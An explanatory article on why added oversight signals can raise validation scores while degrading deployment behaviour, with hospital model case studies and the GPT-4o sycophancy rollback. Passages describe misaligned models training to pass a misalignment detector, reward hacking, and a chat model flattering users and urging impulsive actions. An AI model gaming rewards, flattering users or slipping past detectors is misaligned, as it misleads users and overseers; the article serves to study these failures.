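# When extra oversight signals improve validation but degrade deployment behaviour

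## What an added oversight signal is and how its benefit is measured

An added oversight signal is information that a developer adds to a machine-learning system, beyond its existing objective, to improve or monitor its behaviour. The signal may be a detector's output, an extra term in a reward, a new input or a new batch of training examples. For example, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for its GPT-4o model. Developers usually judge such a signal by training the system with it and scoring the result on data not used in training, and they keep the signal if the score improves.

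Benchmarks, which are shared test sets with a fixed scoring rule, began as an aid to funding decisions, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and are now the main basis on which researchers accept a new method. But the developer cares about the target, which is the behaviour the system ought to show, whether or not anyone measures it. The target matters most in deployment, when the system runs on real inputs after release. A test score is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, and it can rise while the target behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

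### Five places where a signal can enter

Suppose a company has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions, and an engineer there has built a detector that estimates whether an answer contains a false statement. The engineer can use the detector in five ways.

The detector's output can be an input to a predictor. For example, a program that uses topic and length to select answers for a person to check before they go out could use the detector's output as well. The detector can also be part of the reward, so that the assistant loses points in training for every flagged answer. People who label answers as good or bad can see the detector's output while they work, and the assistant then trains on their labels. The detector can also supply extra training examples, such as a few thousand flagged answers with the errors corrected. Or the engineer can keep the detector out of training, train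 four versions of the assistant, and release the one with the fewest flagged answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort the uses of reward models along similar lines: picking or steering answers while the system runs, filtering or labelling data, and supplying the reward in training. A reward model is one kind of grader, a program or model that scores outputs; graders are also called "verifiers" or "judges". Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on standard tests may be a poor guide to how well it performs in these uses.

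Where a detector is used can matter more than how good it is. Two measures of its quality are the true positive rate, which is the share of bad outputs it flags, and the number of false positives, which are good outputs it flags. For a grader that hands out rewards, a false positive is instead a wrong output that earns a reward. Matt MacDermott's post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what the developer intended. A detector flags 90% of misaligned models and, by mistake, 10% of aligned ones.

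Suppose the developer trains a model from a random idea, discards it if the detector flags it, and tries again until one passes. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer adds the detector to the training objective as a penalty. If every misaligned model that fails the detector is very close to a misaligned model that passes, training can change the model just enough to pass while leaving it misaligned. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned drops back to about 10%.

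The 50% follows from the set-up, but MacDermott concedes that the 10% is a judgement about the path training would take. One commenter objected that real training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which would make selection less useful. Selection with a weak detector helps little in any case. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, it raises the chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against any general rule because ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, some of which are more useful in training and others when held out for validation.

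### What training on a reward does

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a point if the room is within two degrees of the target. It chooses at random at first, but the algorithm raises the probability of choices that led to more points. Over many rounds, the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns a temperature into a choice. For a language model, the user's prompt takes the place of the temperature, the choice is a whole answer, and the score often comes from a grader.

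The target affects this loop only through the reward. If the thermometer is directly above the heater, the policy that earns the most reward will hold the thermometer at 70 degrees while the far side of the room stays cold.

Developers therefore often add a brake. A policy that maximises a learned reward and nothing else may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so training maximises a difference instead:

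average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference is usually the model before this stage of training. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the new policy gives it half the time, the ratio is 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2. With β at 0.1, each such answer lowers the reward by about 0.62 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

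The penalty does not change the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do by restricting how much the policy can change. The paper notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty, including runs where fixed rules supply the reward.

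### What a held-out set can show

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on the simple trick of splitting data into a part for training and a part for testing. Lambert describes how developers often also separate a validation set, which they use to steer development, from a test set, which they hold back. The validation score is performance on data that the developer kept out of training but usually drew from the same source as the training data.

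If the developer picked the held-out examples at random, a system with such a score should do about as well, on average, on future data from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a kind of contract about aggregate performance. The score is useful because a model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on fresh ones.

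A good held-out score does not guarantee good performance on data from other sources. D'Amour and colleagues stress that one training procedure can produce many models with equally good held-out scores but quite different behaviour in deployment, and the developer cannot tell from the score which one they have. Held-out data also cannot correct a faulty measure. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a system performs worse on new examples of the same task than on its training examples, from over-optimisation, where the system does improve on the proxy but the proxy diverges from what users want.

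A held-out set can also become less reliable through contamination or reuse. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens most often because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Developers check for it by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. The effect of reuse is harder to notice. A developer who uses one validation set to choose among hundreds of versions gradually fits those choices to that set, even if none of its examples enters training. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposed letting analysts access the set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example. A simpler safeguard is an independent measure, meaning a measure of the target that the developer used neither to train the system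 nor to choose between versions.

### Why the two changes can have opposite signs

ΔV is the change in validation score when the signal is added, and ΔD is the change the signal causes in target behaviour in deployment. The developer sees that ΔV is positive and infers that ΔD is positive too.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the measured reward rises while the real value falls. A robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the reward counts only the attic. Switching from a policy of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to one of cleaning only the attic raises the measured reward from 0 to 1 (ΔV = +1) and lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1 (ΔD = −1). If the reward had counted both the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy could have raised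 the reward while lowering the owner's value, so an incomplete proxy is sometimes safe.

Optimising one reward function as a stand-in for another is seldom safe in general. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, once policies may choose at random among actions, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function that isn't indifferent therefore defines a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some change in policy raises one total reward and lowers the other. The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that training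 will make it, and the paper describes its definitions as conservative.

Empirical results are somewhat more favourable than the theorem. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that scores on same-source data and on shifted data rise together for a wide range of models, with some exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found real datasets on which the two move in opposite directions. So a positive ΔV is often decent evidence that a model will also score better on other data, but neither result shows whether the score measures the right thing.

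### Three causes of a gap

Two intermediate quantities help to locate the trouble. Let G be the gain in validation score that would remain after averaging over many training runs and unlimited validation data, and let H be the gain in that same score on deployment inputs. If the score and the target share a scale, then

ΔV − ΔD = (ΔV − G) + (G − H) + (H − ΔD)

ΔV − G comes from chance. G − H comes from distribution shift, which means that the data the system is later used on differs from the data it was trained and validated on. H − ΔD comes from error in the measure, which training can increase.

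Training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, including bad outputs that the signal rates as good. Skalse and colleagues give an everyday example: some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the ratings. In machine learning, raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the target is called reward hacking. An older form of the idea is Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made reward hacking a named safety problem, with the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes.

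Later papers differ on what counts as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term only when the final policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. Under its definition, a proxy can track the true reward well under the starting policy but poorly in situations that policy rarely reaches. For example, bleach use may track cleanliness well enough until a robot is rewarded for using bleach. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the term now covers several mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward to tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and advises against pooling them into one rate.

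A signal can also be accurate on all the data the developer has and still fail later. A shortcut is a regularity that predicts the right answer in the available data but isn't part of the task and can fail elsewhere. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a recogniser can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the old recogniser is right 90% of the time everywhere. The developer adds a grass detector as an input, and the new version is right on 98% of cows on grass and 40% of other cows. If 95% of the validation photographs show grass, accuracy in validation rises by about 5 percentage points. If only half the deployment photographs show grass, accuracy in deployment falls by 21 points.

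Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped scattered reports of such failures under the name "shortcut learning". They trace the idea to unintended cue learning in psychology, citing laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They treat reward hacking as a relative of shortcut learning, and the two do overlap. The distinction is useful to developers because reward hacking comes from a flaw in the reward, while shortcut learning comes from a mismatch between the available data and future data.

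Chance alone can raise a validation score, even when the test has no flaw. If twenty pupils guess every answer on a ten-question true-or-false quiz, the odds are about two in three that at least one will score eight or more. If that pupil used a new pen, the pen might seem to have helped, but the pupil's expected score on the next quiz is still five. Training runs also vary by luck, because each depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. A developer who tries many signals and keeps the best scorer can therefore mistake a lucky run for a useful signal. Statistical tests estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce.

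Each cause needs a different test. To catch an exploited error, the developer has to score the outputs with a measure that is independent of the faulty signal. The developer can detect a shortcut by testing on inputs from another source, or on inputs that deliberately break the regularity, such as cows on beaches. Chance gains shrink when the developer repeats the training with new seeds and scores more examples. These steps don't expose the other two causes, because a flaw in the reward or the data can produce the same false gain on every run.

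## Hospital risk models that relied on clinicians' orders and scanner marks

Suppose a program diagnoses a disease that half of all patients have. At first it uses one input, the core feature, which is right 75% of the time in every hospital. A developer then adds a second input, the type of scanner used for the patient's image. In the hospital that supplied the validation data, staff take a portable scanner to the beds of the sickest patients, so the scanner type alone is right 90% of the time. In another hospital, staff use the portable scanner mostly for routine checks, and the scanner type is right only 30% of the time. The two inputs are assumed to err independently.

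The best way to combine independent clues is to add their log-odds. A clue's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. In the validation hospital they are:

core feature: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

added feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

Each number counts as positive if the feature points to disease and negative if it points to health, and the program predicts disease if the total is above zero. When the core feature points to disease and the added feature to health, the total is 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10, so the program predicts health. When the two are reversed, the total is +1.10 and the program predicts disease. The total always has the sign of the added feature, and the core feature affects only the program's confidence.

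Accuracy therefore rises from 75% to 90% in the validation hospital but falls from 75% to 30% in the other hospital. When the two features disagree there, the core feature is right seven times out of eight, but the program always follows the added one. The added feature still improves overall accuracy if more than three-quarters of the patients in deployment come from hospitals like the validation hospital. A weaker added feature would have been safer. If it had been right 70% of the time in validation, its log-odds would have been only 0.85, too little to outweigh the core feature, so it would never have changed an answer.

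### Sepsis prediction

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that gives each inpatient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

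Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Part of that gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis rather than from the model's inputs. One of the 2021 researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis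 prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They used data from 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each one, they took the highest score the model gave before a cut-off time, and they repeated this with different cut-offs. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They counted a patient as flagged if the highest score before the cut-off reached six, the hospital's alert threshold.

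| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first treatment or test order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure is of little use to a doctor because it includes scores from after the patient clearly had sepsis. Most evaluations stop when the patient meets the formal criteria, but that is still too late, because clinicians had already placed one of the orders by then in 85% of the sepsis cases. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer that would not be there when a prediction could help. Before clinicians placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

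Orders explain only part of the drop in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a hospital stay. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If any model would lose that 0.09 by predicting earlier, orders could account for about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop.

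The ranking of the two models also reversed, with the Epic model 0.02 ahead under the usual evaluation but 0.04 behind when evaluated before clinicians had acted. This matches the pattern of a positive ΔV with a negative ΔD, although the models differ in more than their use of orders and the data come from one medical centre. Fitting the hospital records well was enough to produce this failure, without the kind of optimisation pressure that leads a language model to exploit a reward.

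Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted decision trees and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that it also addressed earlier methodological concerns, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. They followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. When its predictions were correct, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria and did worse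 than version 2 at every site.

So a sepsis model can be useful before doctors act. It is harder to tell which change helped, because Epic made several at once and all four health systems tuned the model locally. The study's definition of sepsis may also make the model look better than it is. A patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study left out any case that every doctor missed. Alerts from version 2 were live during the study and could have prompted some of those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that version 1 had already been sending alerts.

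False alarms remain a problem with version 2. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospitalisation counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. According to Epic figures cited by Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

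### Chest X-rays

Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could recognise individual hospital systems from the chest X-ray itself, for example by a metal token that one hospital's staff placed in the picture. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped the classifier predict whether a patient had pneumonia.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana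 images.

Using only the hospital to rank patients, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, scores 0.861 on the combined test. The network could easily have used this rule, because a similar network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. On Mount Sinai images alone, the network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.805, against 0.802 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai. On NIH images it scored 0.733, against 0.750 for a network trained only at NIH. Combining the data hardly changed how well the network separated sick from healthy patients in the same hospital, so most of the jump to 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

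Still, the extra data did no visible harm in Indiana. The two single-hospital networks scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, and the combined network scored 0.815. The margins of error overlap widely because the Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases. The internal score overstated the benefit of combining the data, but there may still have been some benefit.

Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the cause. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the network did about as well on Indiana images as on internal ones. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. The groups were otherwise alike, so the imbalance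 between hospitals must have raised the internal score.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the University of Washington suspected a more extreme imbalance in models that diagnosed the disease from chest X-rays. If all the infected patients come from one dataset and all the healthy ones from another, a model can get a perfect score by recognising the dataset. One of the researchers, Joseph Janizek, told the university's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system succeed without learning "any true disease pathology". The models probably did little direct damage. Janizek's colleague DeGrave said in Imaging Technology News that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

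Performance can also drop when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the set that also supplied the training data and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later. Hospital marks cannot easily explain that difference, but changes in the patients, the disease or the equipment might. A developer who checked only for hospital marks would miss those changes.

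### Models that tie in validation and differ in use

In the scanner example, every competent training run learns the same bad rule, because the added feature is the better predictor on the validation data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model needs the marks to get the best validation score. But a model meant to help with diagnosis would be given photographs taken before anyone had marked the skin.

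D'Amour and colleagues focus more on underspecification, their term for when models from one training procedure perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment. Nothing in such a procedure favours the models that behave well in deployment.

Geirhos and colleagues show how such a tie can arise by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A model could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and all three rules would pass a test on held-out pictures with the same layout. Their network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. More pictures from the same source would not have helped, since they would have had the same layout. A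 convolutional network would have helped, because it looks for the same patterns all over an image and could not have used position in this way.

The random seed alone can determine which rule a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The average could have dropped because the pixelated photographs were harder to classify. The wider spread is the sign of underspecification, because it means that models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs had learned different things.

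Ten versions of a clinical model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only by random seed, also varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test. Most patients have the test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but doctors also order it at other times for patients they worry have the condition, so the time of a test partly reflects the doctor's concern. They trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs with five random seeds each, and all 15 scored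 similarly on the standard evaluation. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only by seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients.

In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamp from the inputs, and the model did just as well on the standard test. Dropping an input can leave validation performance unchanged even when some versions of the model depend on it heavily, and it removes one way for those versions to fail.

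### Does a better validation score predict better performance elsewhere?

Despite these cases, the broadest evidence suggests that validation scores are informative about performance on new data. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. For several well-known collections of photographs, accuracy on the familiar kind of data predicted accuracy on the shifted data almost perfectly. On one standard image set and a later reproduction of it, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation between 1,060 models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The models usually did worse on the shifted data but kept their order. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved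 models along the same line.

One of their exceptions involves medical images of breast tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital that was absent from training. The spread remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds did not fully explain it.

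Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern in these same tissue images, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on new data. They took ten pretrained networks, retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, and recorded the results after each of ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, extra passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. A second method, which trained 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features, produced a wider range of models and showed the trade-off clearly. When they kept only the models from the tenth pass and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by sampling too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other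 datasets.

In a simple linear model, they prove that adding one more spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data, provided that the feature's relation to the answer changes enough between the two. The scanner example fits this pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data, combined with many nuisance features that have no bearing on the task, can also be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions.

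The findings are compatible because the result depends on the size of the shift between the training data and the new data. If the same features predict the answer in both, a model that uses them better will improve on both, which is the usual result when the shift is mild. As the shift grows, more of the features that worked in training become unreliable. Accuracy on new data may vary widely among models with the same validation score, or fall as that score rises. Under an extreme shift, no model does well on the new data. Teney and colleagues propose roughly this ordering but call it informal, and they say it is difficult to estimate how often the inverse pattern occurs.

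The evidence from Miller and colleagues is weaker for added signals, because most of their models differed in design, settings or amount of training but used the same source of data. Adding a detector's output or a record of doctors' orders changes the information that a model can use. The closest comparison in their study is pretraining on a different collection of images. For some tasks, the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the other models, but for photographs from wildlife cameras they followed a different one.

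A trade-off found in one set of models may not apply to others. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods for the tissue images build in extra knowledge about the task, and that these methods are more accurate than any model in the team's own experiments, on both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

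## User thumbs ratings added to GPT-4o's reward

The hospital models learned from existing records, but developers can also add a signal to the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest official account. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

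Each GPT-4o update combined many small training changes that OpenAI had tested separately. The candidate changes for this update included better use of user feedback, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI had a reason to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings. Such a model learns from ratings of single answers, whereas a standard reward model learns from comparisons between two answers. The person who gives a thumbs rating is always the one who wrote the prompt, and Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person does both.

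### Four checks and a decision to launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release. Its offline evaluations scored the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results for this update generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Neither included a test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

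OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Finally, in-house experts talked with the model. Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. So users' approval probably influenced the release twice, once in the reward and again in the choice between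 versions.

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch.

OpenAI weighed good metrics against subjective doubts and launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

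That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI went back to it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Since GG was sycophantic before the new reward signal was added in April, that signal is unlikely to have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

### How an added reward can undo an older one

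OpenAI's explanation is that the changes, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on predicted ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is

total reward = primary score + w × rating score

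where w is the weight on ratings. The candid reply leads by 0.4 on the primary reward and trails by 0.7 on ratings, so the flattering reply wins once 0.7w exceeds 0.4, which happens when w is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The primary reward still prefers candour as strongly as before.

With a KL penalty, behaviour starts to change well before that point. Suppose these are the only two replies, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the candid reply at odds of e^(lead/β) to 1, where the lead is the candid reply's total minus the other's.

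| Weight on ratings | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 55% |

Testing each change separately can miss the problem. Suppose the developer sets w at 0.4, which leaves the candid reply 0.12 ahead. Another change, tested without the ratings, gives the flattering reply an extra 0.2 and leaves the candid reply 0.20 ahead. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.08. OpenAI described a similar pattern, in which changes that had each looked beneficial may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

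But OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and it published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that teams had examined what went into HH and found that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts are consistent, but they all come from inside the company and none includes a measurement of the ratings' effect. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

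Lambert thinks the episode was partly ordinary over-optimisation of a reward model that was too easy to exploit, and he rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He also says the new model may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. Good average scores would then have been accurate but of little help in deciding whether to release it.

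### Why the A/B test was weak evidence

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The company had just added the same kind of thumbs data to the reward. A model that had learned only to flatter would also get more thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely whether the update made the model better or only more pleasing.

Real users gave the ratings in the A/B test, so a gain could not come merely from a reward model mispredicting what users would like. The test also used current conversations, which made a large shift between test and deployment less likely. But it could not show whether users' immediate approval matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Flattery can also raise preferences and return visits, even though these are separate measurements. OpenAI needed an independent measure, such as candour ratings from people who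 had not written the prompts. It later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

### Experiments with user reactions as a reward

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then released the versions to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each.

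| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell even though its weight never changed. This supports the general mechanism OpenAI proposed, in which an added reward weakens an older one, but the evidence comes from another company's model and does not measure sycophancy directly. The tone became more cheerful, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave.

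Before this experiment, the reward model had seemed very reliable. Across ten earlier model versions not trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. It also correctly predicted the direction of the later change, an increase in hearts. But the live test used hearts as its main measure of success, so it had the same weakness as OpenAI's. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the replies and counting words. They considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a reasonable balance and saw no repeated goodbyes from it.

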